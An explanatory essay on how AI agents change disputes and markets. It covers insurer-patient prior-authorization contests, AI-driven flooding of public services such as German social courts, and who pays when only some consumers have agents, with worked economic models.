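Carmel Shachar, a health law professor at Harvard, told Stateline's *AI vs. AI* that she didn't want an "AI-enabled treadmill that just speeds up". Economists have a simple model of this problem, the Tullock contest. Two sides compete for a prize worth *V*, such as the cost of a treatment. They produce *x*₁ and *x*₂ units of argument, such as letters, at a cost of *c*₁ and *c*₂ per unit. Each side's chance of winning is its share of the total, so side one wins with probability *x*₁/(*x*₁ + *x*₂).

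Side one keeps writing until the next letter would add no more to its expected winnings than it costs, which happens when

*V* × *x*₂/(*x*₁ + *x*₂)² = *c*₁

Side two stops when the same is true for it, with the subscripts swapped. Dividing one condition by the other gives *x*₁/*x*₂ = *c*₂/*c*₁, so a side whose letters cost half as much writes twice as many. Side one's chance of winning is therefore

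*c*₂/(*c*₁ + *c*₂)

and each side spends

*V* × *c*₁ × *c*₂/(*c*₁ + *c*₂)²

With a $1,000 prize and letters that cost $50 each before AI, the model gives these results:

| | Insurer's letters | Patient's letters | Insurer's chance of winning | Each side spends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pay $50 a letter | 5 | 5 | 50% | $250 |
| Both pay $25 | 10 | 10 | 50% | $250 |
| Insurer pays $5, patient $50 | 16.5 | 1.7 | 91% | $83 |
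| Both pay $5 | 50 | 50 | 50% | $250 |

If the cost of writing a letter halves for both sides, each side's chance of winning and total spending stay the same, and the number of letters doubles. If only the insurer's cost falls to a tenth, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 91%, and total spending falls by two thirds because it's no longer worthwhile for the patient to write much. Low spending on disputes can therefore be a sign that one side has given up.

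The patient then has a strong reason to get AI too. If her letters also cost $5, her expected gain after costs rises from $8 to $250, so she would pay up to about $240 for the tool. But using it only returns both sides to where they were before either had AI, except that someone now has to read 100 letters instead of 10.

Winning may be worth more to the patient than the insurer would save if it won, in which case she writes more and her odds improve. This doesn't change the effect of an equal percentage fall in both sides' costs.

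### Whether AI has cut costs

The Peterson institute's findings fit this prediction. In January 2026 it brought together senior people from insurers, hospitals, technology companies, investment firms and federal agencies. The institute concluded that AI may have lowered what each organisation spends on a prior authorization request but had not lowered costs across the system. Several participants described "bot wars", in which automated messages multiply on both sides. One person from the medical side said, "Bots don't get tired of asking questions, so my review queue keeps growing." Each round of a request costs the insurer an estimated $40–50 and the doctor's side $20–30, so extra rounds can soon use up any savings.

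This evidence is testimony from a closed workshop, not a measurement of costs. PHTI also attributes the lack of savings to the expense of buying and running the software. Start-up costs should shrink over the next few years, but costs caused by the contest between the two sides would not, so researchers could use later data to tell them apart.

PHTI is firmer about medical billing, where it concludes that AI is raising spending. US doctors bill office visits by complexity, up to level 5. Many hospitals now use AI scribes, which listen to visits and write the notes, and fuller notes justify billing at higher levels. After one hospital group adopted a scribe, level 4 visits by existing patients rose by 7% and level 5 visits by 5%, bringing in an extra $1,004 a month per clinician. PHTI estimates that scribes save each doctor about two hours a year, worth $400 at $200 an hour, while the extra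 billing brings in about $12,000.

Some of the extra billing is probably accurate, since doctors used to leave out work they had done, but it still means higher bills for the same care. Insurers have responded by automatically paying some claims at a lower level. Those cuts may hit practices that never bought a scribe and so got none of the extra income. These practices tend to be smaller and more rural.

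*AI as Administrative Infrastructure* (2026) describes an "automation arms race" in which hospitals and insurers both profit while total costs rise. That can't happen in the contest model, where the prize is fixed and both sides end up where they began. In billing, the prize can grow because hospitals collect more and insurers cover it by raising premiums, which employers and patients pay.

### What could end the contest

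In the model, another letter always helps, but a patient usually gets only one or two appeals to the insurer and one outside review, and a human reviewer has limited time to read. If she reads only the first ten pages of a submission, an eleventh page helps neither side.

Software can still increase the number of cases. If ten times as many marketplace patients sought outside review, reviewers would have about 59,000 cases a year instead of 5,900, and neither patients nor insurers would consider the reviewers' time when deciding whether to continue a dispute. In New York, the number of outside appeals rose between 2019 and 2025, and the share that patients won rose from 38% to almost 53%, according to the news site Healthcare Dive. Patients may have become better at appealing, or insurers may have refused more care that they should have covered. It is impossible to tell which from the trend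 alone, and the trend began before language models were widely used.

A human reviewer is a weaker safeguard if she sees only what software has prepared. Mello and colleagues therefore want insurers to attest that AI handles only straightforward approvals, and that a medical professional judges harder cases without an AI summary that recommends refusal. Some insurers might find this too slow, but if AI made the decisions, the wording of requests would matter more. *Disparities in AI‐Based Prior Authorization for Head and Neck Reconstruction* tested language models as reviewers. The models were far more likely to recommend one operation when the request stated that the surgeon preferred it and expected it to work better. A reviewer should give weight to a surgeon's reasons, but software could add such a statement to every request.

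Some disputes depend on facts that are easy to check, and extra argument does little to settle them. Mathew Evins, a 68-year-old in Florida, learned 48 hours before back surgery that his insurer wouldn't pay. His doctor's appeal and a letter Evins wrote with a chatbot both failed. Sheer Health, a company that uses both AI and staff, then found a coding error in his records, and the insurer approved the surgery about three weeks later. KFF found that when marketplace insurers refused to pay for care patients had already received, 25% of the reasons they gave were administrative and only 5% were lack of medical need.

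The model can include this by giving one side's letters more weight. Suppose the records support the patient so clearly that each of her letters counts as much as nine of the insurer's. If letters cost both sides the same, she wins 90% of the time and each side spends $90 instead of $250. Spending falls because clear evidence leaves the insurer with less to gain from arguing.

Shared electronic rules could prevent many of these factual disputes. From 1 January 2027 a federal rule requires Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and HealthCare.gov plans to let doctors' software check whether a treatment needs approval, fetch the list of required documents and receive the decision. Insurers must answer urgent requests within 72 hours and others within seven days. The rule doesn't cover most employer plans. More than 50 insurers have separately promised to answer at least 80% of complete electronic requests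 in real time by 2027.

Early trials are promising, though the figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. UnitedHealth's Optum division reported that automated checks on drug requests at the Cleveland Clinic cut appeals by 88% and refusals for missing information by 68%. An executive on the reviewing side told the trade magazine Medical Economics that AI prompts asking doctors for missing details had reduced such gaps by 30–40% and lowered refusals.

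Electronic rules won't settle disagreements about whether a patient needs a treatment, because each insurer still sets its own medical criteria. Four large US insurers require prior authorization for more than 5,000 procedure codes between them, but all four require it for only 3% of those codes. *Could an artificial intelligence approach to prior authorization be more human?* (Lenert, Lane and Wehbe, 2023) proposes AI that makes decisions as an expert panel that includes patient representatives would. If insurers and doctors both accepted its decisions, neither would gain by sending more letters. But an insurer that agreed to this would give up its power to set stricter criteria than its competitors, and PHTI's participants thought that aligning criteria would require insurers to restructure how they define medical need.

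## When agents multiply requests to public services

An insurer that receives more AI-written appeals can decide how much to spend on software to handle them. A German social court, which hears disputes over benefits, pensions and health insurance, has to read whatever claimants send, even if a chatbot wrote hundreds of pages of it and made up the case law. Many other public services can't turn people away either, and they have only enough staff for the number of requests they got when asking was harder.

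### What counts as flooding

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) defines agentic flooding as a "surge in the volume or complexity of requests" to a government service, caused by AI agents, that substantially strains the service. The paper calls flooding quantitative when the number of requests rises, and qualitative when each request becomes more complex, which usually means longer. The two need different remedies, because a limit of one request per person does not stop someone from filing a 300-page statement of claim. The paper's definition of "agent" includes ordinary chatbots, so agentic flooding can include complaints that people have a chatbot write and then send themselves.

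Ten thousand honest claims can flood an office that has staff for two thousand. Flooding is a separate problem from fraud, which can involve a single forged medical certificate. The two overlapped in Brazil, where some people used AI-generated medical certificates to try to get disability benefits.

Ordinary growth in demand has causes other than AI agents, such as a recession or a new benefit. Reports to Boston's city services rose by 33% after the city introduced an app for making them. Like an agent, the app made it easier to ask, but the rise wasn't agentic flooding because no AI was involved. A service that easily copes with extra AI-written requests isn't flooded either.

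### What 84 cases can show

Schmitz and colleagues looked for flooding in 12 countries. For each country and each of 13 areas of government, such as taxes or housing, a language model with web search suggested services that might be affected, 2,288 in all. Further model runs gathered evidence, and a human reviewer checked the results. A service had to pass three tests:

1. There is a plausible way for AI to make requests to this service cheaper.
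2. An official statement or another good source shows that demand has changed in a way that fits.
3. A government source or a reputable outside source has attributed the change to AI.

The third test excluded the most services, and 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions passed all three. Officials blamed AI in 58 of them. In 87% of the 84 cases, the main cause was people using a language model to write a sophisticated letter and doing everything else themselves. The study found no clear sign of agents using government websites on their own, but it came out in August 2026, shortly before Meta released Muse.

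The third test records what officials and observers believe, so it can't show that AI caused a surge. An official may correctly identify longer letters as chatbot-written but wrongly assume that the senders wouldn't have written otherwise. An understaffed agency may also find AI a convenient explanation for its backlog. Schmitz and colleagues reply that so many separate bodies are unlikely to have made the same mistake. This agreement is good evidence that people are sending AI-written text, but weaker evidence that AI accounts for most of the extra requests, since officials in different countries may be repeating a popular explanation. Only 25 of the cases have yearly figures, and some of those figures began rising before ChatGPT came out in 2022.

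The study also cannot measure how common flooding is. Dividing 84 by 2,288 gives 3.7%, but the model picked services that seemed likely to be affected, and the tests left out any service whose problems nobody had publicly linked to AI. Officials may also be missing cases that don't involve long text, because a tax return that an agent filled in looks like any other, while an AI-written letter that cites non-existent judgments is easy to spot.

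Researchers could get better evidence by reading the requests themselves, as they can with court filings. Schmitz and colleagues cite a study by Shah and Levy that found a "dramatic increase" since 2022 in the share and average length of US federal cases brought by people without lawyers.

The study describes the strain so far as moderate and an acute collapse as unlikely. Some press coverage has been more alarming. Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* reported a warning that public authorities would soon run out of capacity unless they acted quickly.

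### German social courts

The best figures come from Germany, where social courts charge claimants nothing and don't require a lawyer. In 2025 new lawsuits rose by 10% and urgent applications, which ask for a provisional ruling within weeks, rose by 47%, according to a judges' journal cited in Walsroder Zeitung's *Sozialgerichte* (2026). In Duisburg, urgent applications rose from 705 to 1,080. In Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026), the court's president attributes the jump largely to AI. Many applicants had no lawyer and used chatbots because they couldn't find one or to overcome a language barrier. Germany has about 1,600 specialist lawyers in social law, compared with 11,300 in employment law.

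Judges in Hesse complain about both the number and the quality of these filings, which often contain wrong facts and faulty citations. When the court asks a question, claimants may send another long AI-written text that doesn't fully answer it and contains new errors. Claimants trust the AI's legal assessment more than the court's, according to Hessisches Landessozialgericht's *Die hessische Sozialgerichtsbarkeit 2025/2026* (2026), the annual report of the state's higher social court.

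It is harder to say how much of the increase AI caused. The courts don't count AI-written filings, and claimants rarely label them, so Sozialgericht Gelsenkirchen's *Pressemappe 2026* (2026) relies on judges' experience. The judges believe AI helped write a considerable share of filings about the basic income for jobseekers, but the share varies between areas of law. Asked about Germany's other courts, the federal government told the Bundestag that it had no concrete findings of a current increase.

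The timing in Hesse also suggests that AI wasn't the only cause. New cases there fell slightly in 2023 and 2024, when anyone could already use a chatbot. They began to rise in the second quarter of 2025, and in the first quarter of 2026 they were 46% higher than a year earlier. People may have taken a while to start using chatbots for legal letters, but the higher court also points to a weak economy, rising living costs and welfare reforms. In Duisburg, a regional authority changed how it approves assistants for disabled children in nurseries, which led to disputes that mostly reached the court as urgent cases.

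The courts have been busier before. Hesse had 20,330 new cases in 2025, up from 17,067 in 2024 but well below the 27,879 of 2018, when disputes over health insurance had more than doubled. Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026) shows the same pattern in North Rhine-Westphalia, Duisburg's state, which had 89,384 lawsuits in 2018, 60,671 in 2024 and 66,308 in 2025. A return to earlier caseloads can still strain a court, because each filing now takes longer to read and planners had been discussing job cuts while caseloads fell.

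So far the delays are small. Duisburg's backlog grew by 4.4% in 2025, but its average lawsuit took 13.65 months, about a month less than the year before. In Hesse the average rose from 20 months to 20.7. Courts handle urgent cases first, so any further delay will probably fall on people with ordinary lawsuits.

### Australian records and Dutch house values

Australia's government has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, which let anyone ask for government documents. It cited a wave of AI-generated requests. Opposition and minor-party politicians called the changes "undemocratic", according to a 2025 Guardian report that Schmitz and colleagues cite.

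A fee would deter a bot that sends hundreds of requests, but it would also deter a local campaigner who wants one document that might embarrass a minister. Officials who dislike scrutiny therefore gain from a fee even if AI is a minor problem. Before deciding whether to charge one, the government could publish how many requests came from the same few senders. If most did, a limit on each sender would be enough, but it would need some proof of identity, or one person could send requests under fifty names.

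In the Netherlands, objections to the values that municipalities put on homes for tax purposes have surged. A homeowner who wins an objection saves money, and companies can handle objections for many homeowners in return for a share of the proceeds. Such companies were sending bulk claims from templates long before language models, for example for delayed flights, so the surge could come from their business model as much as from AI. In response, a Dutch reform stopped them from collecting fees on certain types of request, while leaving homeowners free to object themselves.

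### Which services are most exposed

Schmitz and colleagues list 13 factors that may predict flooding. Five affect how likely it is: what agents can do, who has access to them, how easily they can use the service's website or forms, how much effort a request used to take, and how much a successful one is worth. The other eight affect how much harm flooding does. Four of these concern how well the service can absorb extra work, for instance by using standardised data that software can process. The last four concern the consequences of the government's response: rigid budgets and rules, a legal duty to process every request, a budget that assumes few people will claim, and a high cost for each successful claim.

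The greatest near-term risk from agents' requests is probably to services that are valuable to claimants but complicated to use, and that have relied on the difficulty of applying to limit demand. People make a claim when it is worth more to them than the effort it takes. If a claim is worth little, few people will make it even when it takes no effort. If it was always easy to make, most people who wanted it have already applied. If it is valuable but hard to make, many people may have decided it was too much trouble, and agents make it worthwhile for all of them at once. A service with a firm legal limit, such as one tax return a year, has some protection.

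One example is challenges to council tax bands in England, which determine how much a home's occupants pay in local tax. In *Flood warning*, published in Computer Weekly, Tom Loosemore, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, describes asking an AI agent whether his band was fair. The agent reported that his band was higher than all his neighbours'. He stopped it there, but he says it could have gone on to compare floor areas and past sale prices using public data, write the appeal and submit it. He estimated that this would have taken one click and cost about 12p.

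Suppose a lower council tax band would save a household £250 a year for five years, and a challenge has a one in twenty chance of winning. The challenge is worth £62.50 on average. If it takes six hours, and the household values its time at £15 an hour, the effort costs £90 and the challenge isn't worth making. With an agent that needs ten minutes of the household's attention and 12p, the cost falls to about £2.60, and a challenge is worthwhile at any chance better than about one in 480. This ignores the risk that officials raise the band instead. But if an official spends two hours at £30 an hour on each reply, the public pays £60 to process a request that may be worth less than £3 to the person who sent it.

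Council tax looks less worrying on the other factors. The evidence is mostly public data, so officials could check challenges with similar software. They could also use it to find and correct wrong bands themselves, so people in those bands would not need to appeal. The 13 factors come from theory and past surges in demand, and nobody has yet tested how well they predict floods of requests.

### Fees, redesign or AI

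Governments responded explicitly to flooding in 56% of the 84 cases, usually with narrow or non-binding measures such as guidance on using AI. Schmitz and colleagues sort the more substantial responses into three kinds:

| Response | Share of cases | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding friction | 17% | Japan blocked some internet addresses from commenting on its energy plan | Deters people with good claims too |
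| Redesigning the service | 15% | South Korea let people check whether court case numbers are genuine | Larger reforms take years |
| Using AI to process requests | 25% | Brazil improved its detection of AI-generated medical certificates | Laws often restrict automated decisions |

Services in these cases use friction less often than AI tools, but it is the quickest response to a sudden surge in requests. An agency that already takes payments can introduce a fee at short notice, whereas a digital identity system requires agreement among several agencies, funding in advance and often a change in the law. If a service hasn't prepared, friction will probably be its only option when the requests arrive.

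On 20 November 2026 Germany's state justice ministers called for measures against AI-written urgent applications, possibly including a "protective fee", taz (2026) reported. The ministers are examining whether applicants should pay something towards such cases, according to Schebitz (2026), in *Justizministerkonferenz 2026*. Saxony's justice minister was already considering a fee because some statements of claim run to 300 pages, according to Die Sachsen News' *Bericht* (2026).

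Hesse's higher court makes the best case for charging. Someone who pays nothing has no reason to drop a hopeless case, and judges must then decide it. In the council tax example, if the government charged a £20 fee and refunded it to successful claimants, a claim would be worth making only with at least about a one-in-56 chance of winning, up from about one in 480. The household with a one-in-twenty chance would still go ahead if it had £20 to spare.

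Many people in the German social courts can't spare the money for a fee, because they are fighting over the benefit that pays for food and rent. The Hesse court would cover poor claimants through legal aid, as other German courts do. Nearly everyone who sues over the basic income for jobseekers is poor, so most would qualify, and the fee would mainly stop people who couldn't manage the legal aid application. A judge would also still have to look at the file, because legal aid in Germany depends on a case having reasonable prospects.

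Other kinds of friction exclude different people. Requiring an in-person appointment stops many people who are ill, live far away or can't leave work, and the closures of US disability offices deterred people without a high school education most. A cap on requests per person is gentler and targets the few people who send far too much. In Berlin, the administrative court acted against a man who had sent more than 180,000 pages through the courts' online mailbox, according to beck-aktuell's *Mein Justizpostfach* (2026). But a cap works only if the service can tell people apart, and it may block an honest person who has several disputes at once.

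A page limit deserves more attention for the social courts because it addresses long filings, which fees and caps barely affect. It is also unusual in that chatbots make it easier to meet, since they can shorten text as well as lengthen it. The Duisburg court says that it investigates the facts itself in full lawsuits, so a claimant doesn't need a long legal argument. She has to say which decision she is contesting, what is wrong with it and, in an urgent case, why she can't wait.

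A form could ask for that. The judges' association NRV (2026) suggests something similar, with easy digital access to the social courts and help in using it. This would probably reduce bad filings more fairly than a fee, because it would help people who have no lawyer and now turn to a chatbot instead. But it would also make suing easier, so the number of cases might rise.

The Hesse court also wants AI to summarise long filings and check their citations, while judges still decide the cases. Checking citations carries little risk, since a cited judgment either exists or doesn't. Summaries are riskier, because the software may leave out a claimant's one good point if it appears only on page 90.

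Identity systems can reduce both the number of requests and the work in each, because an agency that knows who is applying can limit each person's requests and pre-fill its forms. Over 100 jurisdictions have some form of digital identity, but quality varies widely, and people without one would need another way to apply. *When AI floods government services*, from the Dutch research institute TNO Vector, also suggests paying some benefits automatically, which would remove the application process that agents could flood.

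### Strain on a service, or people claiming what they are owed

The same surge in cases can burden courts and help claimants. *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (Sell, 2026) reports figures from German welfare organisations and a lawyers' association on disputes with jobcentres, the offices that pay the basic income. From January to July 2026, formal objections rose by 31%, lawsuits by 19% and urgent court applications by 125% compared with the same months of 2025. The organisations attribute the rise to hardship and harsh decisions, and want more independent advice. They campaign for claimants, so they have as much reason to stress this explanation as overloaded courts have to stress AI.

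Many of these disputes have merit. In 2025 about a third of completed lawsuits against jobcentres, and between a quarter and a third of objections, led to at least a partial correction. Agency errors or omissions accounted for 51% of the successful objections. Duisburg's rate for basic income lawsuits was lower, at 17%. The corrections suggest that agencies' reviews of their own decisions miss many errors, although the Hesse court argues that claimants need the courts less because agencies must follow the law and already conduct such reviews.

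Urgent applications succeed less often. In Hesse, claimants won at least partly in 16% of the urgent applications that judges decided in 2025. In Saxony the figure was 24%, compared with 26% in 2024, according to Medienservice Sachsen, the state's press service. If AI had mainly added hopeless applications, Saxony's rate should have fallen further, though it varies a lot and was 37% in 2022. Suppose a court with Saxony's 2024 and 2025 success rates decides 100 urgent cases in the first year and 150 in the second. The number of winners rises from 26 to 37 and the number of unsuccessful applications from 74 to 113, so 11 more people get help they urgently need and judges have to work through 39 more unsuccessful applications.

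More successful claims can also strain a budget, even if they cost nothing to process. Like the US forecasts for Medicaid's work rules, the UK's benefit budgets are based on the expectation that some eligible people will miss out. Schmitz and colleagues point out that the Department for Work and Pensions bases its spending forecasts on past take-up, the share of eligible people who receive a benefit.

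Suppose a million people are entitled to £1,000 a year and 70% claim it, so the government budgets £700 million. If agents raise take-up to 90%, the bill is £900 million, although Parliament hasn't changed anything. The government can find another £200 million, cut the payment to about £778, or tighten the rules on who qualifies. The last two are unpopular and need a public decision. Making the form harder would save money less visibly, but once agents can fill it in, it would mostly screen out people without a good agent rather than people who need the money less.

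Loosemore says that many public services survive because slow and confusing processes put eligible people off. He argues that a government that added friction to hold back agents would start an arms race against its own citizens that both sides would lose. He cites a rise of over 60% in UK benefit appeals since 2022, when the first AI tools for benefits appeared, but appeals also depend on how many decisions officials make and how many they get wrong. His prediction about friction is more convincing, because a longer form adds a few seconds for an agent but an evening for a person applying without one. After several rounds, the agency has more to read and people without agents have given up.

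A government could avoid the race by charging a fee or requiring an in-person appointment, either of which can hold back an agent that a longer form wouldn't. But these measures work by excluding people, so some would not get money the government owes them. Loosemore would rather governments clarify their rules, and tighten them where necessary, though he accepts that clear rules leave less room for judgement. A caseworker who now quietly accepts a form two days late from a woman just out of hospital may have to refuse it once thousands of agents request the same exception.

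## Who gains when only some people have agents

When an agent cancels a charge its user would have forgotten, the company loses that money. It can accept a smaller profit or raise its advertised price, which people without agents also pay. Economists worked out the effects of such price rises long before AI agents existed, using hotel bills and bank overdrafts.

### Who pays for a low advertised price

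Gabaix and Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, imagine a hotel room that costs $100 a night to provide and guests who spend another $20 on extras, such as parking and phone calls, that cost the hotel nothing. If hotels compete hard, they advertise the room at $80 and make up the difference from the extras.

A rival could charge $100, include the extras and warn travellers about other hotels' hidden fees. But a traveller who heeds the warning can book the $80 room, bring her own phone and arrive by taxi. If she would pay $10 to avoid that inconvenience, the $80 room effectively costs her $90, which is still less than the honest hotel charges. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". Teaching people about a hidden fee turns them into customers who avoid it, and no hotel earns more by doing that.

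The argument has four premises:

1. Some customers choose by the advertised price alone and later pay a contingent fee, a charge that falls only on people who fail to do something, such as cancel in time.
2. Other customers see the fee coming and can avoid it with effort that is worth less to them than the fee.
3. The company can't tell the two groups apart when they buy, so it offers everyone the same price.
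4. Competition makes companies hand back what they earn from the fee through a lower advertised price.

If all four hold, the people who pay the fee also pay for part of the low price that the others enjoy. This is a cross-subsidy. Armstrong and Vickers (2012), in *Consumer Protection and Contingent Charges*, give a formula for it. Let *C* be the cost of serving a customer, *F* the fee and *s* the share of customers who avoid it. If the fee costs the company nothing to impose, competition sets the advertised price at

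*C* − (1 − *s*) × *F*

Suppose serving a customer costs $80 and an add-on she forgets to cancel costs her $12. If everyone forgets, the company advertises a price of $68 and collects $80 from each customer. If half the customers get agents that cancel the add-on, the company collects the $12 from only half of them, or $6 each on average, so it has to raise the price to $74. Customers without agents now pay $86.

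| Share with agents | Advertised price | Total with an agent | Total without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $68.00 | – | $80.00 |
| 10% | $69.20 | $69.20 | $81.20 |
| 50% | $74.00 | $74.00 | $86.00 |
| 90% | $78.80 | $78.80 | $90.80 |
| 100% | $80.00 | $80.00 | – |

The company breaks even in every row, so whatever agent users save comes from the other customers. An agent always saves its user $12 compared with going without, which gives everyone a reason to get one. But once everyone has one, all customers pay $80 again, and they are worse off than before if the agents cost money.

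The same reasoning applies to insurance, where refusals that patients don't contest help hold down premiums. If half the members get agents that win their appeals, premiums rise. Members without agents pay the higher premium and still go without the treatments they were refused.

### It matters who gets the agent

The table starts from a market where everyone forgets to cancel the add-on. Suppose instead that half the customers already cancel it by hand, so they pay $74 and the forgetful half pay $86. If the careful half get agents, they save a few minutes and nobody's bill changes. If the forgetful half get them, everyone pays $80, which saves each forgetful customer $6 and costs each careful one $6. So agents can shrink the cross-subsidy as well as enlarge it.

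UK overdraft charges suggest how some customers can subsidise others. In 2006, charges for unauthorised overdrafts and bounced payments brought in more than 30% of banks' current account revenue, while customers who stayed in credit paid no account fees. About 23% of accounts incurred at least one such charge, and 1.4 million people paid over £500 each. Armstrong and Vickers think it plausible that the people who paid these charges were poorer on average, though they cite little evidence.

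An agent that watched their balance could have helped many of these people. Only 24% of those charged said they had run short of money or had known they would go over the limit. The rest gave reasons such as forgetting a payment. In US data that Armstrong and Vickers cite, the median customer who paid overdraft fees could have avoided 62% of them by paying another way. If such customers got agents, people who now bank for free would probably have to pay for their accounts.

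### How long the fee would last

Once enough customers have agents, a company may keep the add-on and, as in Gabaix and Laibson's model, cut the fee until nobody bothers to avoid it. It then collects the fee from everyone. If cancelling takes $3 worth of effort, the company can charge everybody $3. This earns more than a $12 fee only if fewer than a quarter of customers would forget to cancel.

Agents make the low fee much less attractive to the company. If cancelling takes 12 cents' worth of effort, a company that wants everyone to pay can charge only 12 cents, so the $12 fee earns more as long as more than 1% of customers would pay it. In this model, making the $12 fee easier to avoid makes it last longer. The result depends on forgetful customers never learning about the fee and never comparing total prices, which is too pessimistic for a monthly charge.

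The premise about competition is also doubtful in some markets. A bank can't easily charge less than nothing for an account. Armstrong and Vickers show that if fees bring in more than the accounts cost to run, the bank keeps the difference as profit. Agents would reduce that profit first, and the price would rise only after it was gone. A subscription service that earns much of its revenue from inattentive customers may be in the same position if it has few close rivals.

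### Agents that compare prices

Well-informed customers sometimes help everyone else. Armstrong and Vickers describe a 1980 model by the economist Hal Varian in which some people know every price and buy from the cheapest seller, while the others pick a seller at random. When more people know every price, sellers cut prices, so the people who pick at random pay less too.

What an agent does therefore matters as much as who has it. An agent that compares total prices before buying puts pressure on every seller, as the assistant in the gift card experiment did. An agent that buys at the lowest advertised price and then cancels the add-on rewards the seller with the biggest add-on, because that seller can advertise the lowest price. The same agent could do both, but if it can reliably cancel add-ons, its user has no reason to avoid sellers that charge for them.

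Better comparison doesn't always lower prices either. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026) models two ways agents could improve it. If agents make it easier to check the same things about each seller, customers in the model gain even after sellers adjust their prices, provided the sellers are of a similar type. If agents instead check more things, customers can lose, because competition may weaken. For example, a caterer can charge more when only two caterers can handle a guest's allergy than when ten can.

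### A simulated rental market

Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, tested the cross-subsidy argument in a simulated car rental market. Language models played the customers, their assistants and six competing sellers. Sellers paid $80 a day to provide a car and rented it out for about $70, so they relied on two charges to make up the difference. One was a preselected add-on of up to $12, which the customer or her assistant could cancel online before a deadline in the small print. The other was a refuelling charge of up to $15, which only the customer could avoid, by driving to a pump. A customer who failed to book a car spent $120 on taxis.

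Huang and Xiao ran 30 of these markets, each with 200 customers, for eight periods without assistants. They then copied each market and ran the copies for another 24 periods. Half the customers received an assistant in some copies, and nobody did in another. Sellers could change their prices and fees in some copies but not in others. A tenth of the customers got no assistant in any copy. Copies of the same market had the same customers and chance events, so the researchers could compare what the same people spent with and without assistants in the market.

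When sellers did not adapt, customers whose assistants could cancel the add-on for them saved $13.70 per rental day, according to the paper's abstract. The results table gives $13.30, measured on the first day. Once sellers had adapted, the saving was $8.70. About $5 of that came from a lower bill, and the other $3.70 came from days when the customer would otherwise have failed to book a car.

Sellers raised the daily rate by $4.40, as the cross-subsidy argument predicts, but people without assistants were hardly worse off because sellers also cut their fees. People without assistants spent $0.38 more per day, with a margin of error of $0.94, while the researchers had forecast an increase of $3.60. They paid for the add-on on 30 percentage points fewer rentals, which saved them an average of up to $3.60 a day at the full $12 price.

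This null result is fragile. In the first ten markets, people without assistants paid $1.71 more, a difference that was barely statistically significant. The next twenty markets showed a slight saving, and pooling all thirty gave the $0.38. When simple rules replaced the language models and sellers followed their pricing software closely, people without assistants paid the forecast $3.60 extra. When a different family of models played every part, people without assistants saved $4.70.

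It is also only a simulation, and its customers read far more than real people do, which probably makes the result look better than it would in real life. They read the rental terms on 82.5% of days, whereas in studies that tracked real online shoppers, between 0.1% and 1% opened a licence agreement. Sellers have more to gain from low fees when customers read carefully, and on average 5.6 of the six sellers held a badge for disclosing their charges and not obstructing cancellation. In a version where language-model sellers faced customers who didn't read, half the sellers obstructed cancellation and customers without assistants paid $5.60 more, though that difference could be due to chance.

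The simulated customers were also bad at completing tasks. One in six without an assistant ended the day with no car, so the $3.70 part of the saving may not carry over to people. Prices were still changing when the simulation ended, so the sellers' response might have been different with more time. The simulation is mainly useful for showing that the cross-subsidy doesn't follow automatically when some customers get agents. It doesn't show how large the effect would be in a real market.

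Before running the markets, Huang and Xiao measured how often customers cancelled the add-on in time. Customers without an assistant did so on 36% of rentals, although they usually read the terms. With an assistant that gave advice, they cancelled in time on 93%, and with one that could also cancel for them, on 97%. When the seller accepted cancellations only by phone, assisted cancellation fell to 13%. In the markets themselves, only about one seller in eighteen, on average, obstructed cancellation in any way. Muse can make phone calls, so a phone requirement may stop fewer agents than it did in this test.

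### Who has an agent

Whether agents widen inequality depends partly on price. Most people can use Muse free, but OpenAI offers Dots only on paid plans. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Dots were at first limited to the most expensive plans partly because they need so much computing (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). OpenAI says efficiency gains later allowed it to offer them on a cheaper plan. Even that plan pays for itself only if the agent catches many forgotten charges, and people who buy a lot are more likely to have them.

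A free agent may be enough to cancel an add-on, which takes little computing, but in a dispute a more capable agent might find evidence or arguments that a weaker one misses. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect some providers to offer a limited free agent alongside a full paid one, and say people may spend heavily on agents for high-stakes transactions if performance depends on computing power. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, cite experiments that found "large disparities" in how well different AI agents negotiated. Someone with a free agent could therefore lose to an insurer's better one for much the same reason that a patient without AI does.

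There is little evidence on who uses agents to deal with companies, so the best available figures are about AI more generally. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, current systems mainly benefit high-income workers in cognitive jobs. Adoption ranges from over half of working-age people in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates to under 10% in many poorer countries. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026), which uses agent configurations on the code-sharing site GitHub, found that adoption rises with wages except among the most educated. But whether current AI tools could handle an occupation's tasks predicted adoption better than wages and education together. A nurse and a programmer may need a refund equally often, so the nurse's low use of coding agents is weak evidence of whether she would use Muse.

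Age may matter more at first. A 2026 Pew Research Center survey found that 49% of US adults use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, and that most non-users are 50 or older (Tech Newsday, *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical*, 2026). People who have never used a chatbot are unlikely to start by giving an agent access to their email and bank accounts.

Figures are even harder to find for disabled people, who could gain more than most from agents, and lose more when companies block them.

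### Where the friction might go

Companies could stop imposing friction if enough customers use agents to avoid it. Shahidi and colleagues argue that agents are most likely to reduce companies' excess profits when those profits come from customers' mistakes, such as choosing a phone contract that doesn't suit how they use their phone. Huang and Xiao found a similar effect when they let sellers' pricing software set the fees in six markets. The share of cases in which a seller charged no fees rose from 19% to 89%, and assistants then saved their users about half as much because there were fewer fees to avoid. The software responded to what customers paid, so it stopped recommending a fee once enough of them avoided it.

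Gabaix and Laibson expected individual fees to fade as customers learned about them, but also expected companies to keep inventing new ones. Similarly, Shahidi and colleagues note that many economists thought the internet would bring sellers' prices together by making comparison easy, but sellers found new ways to make prices hard to compare.

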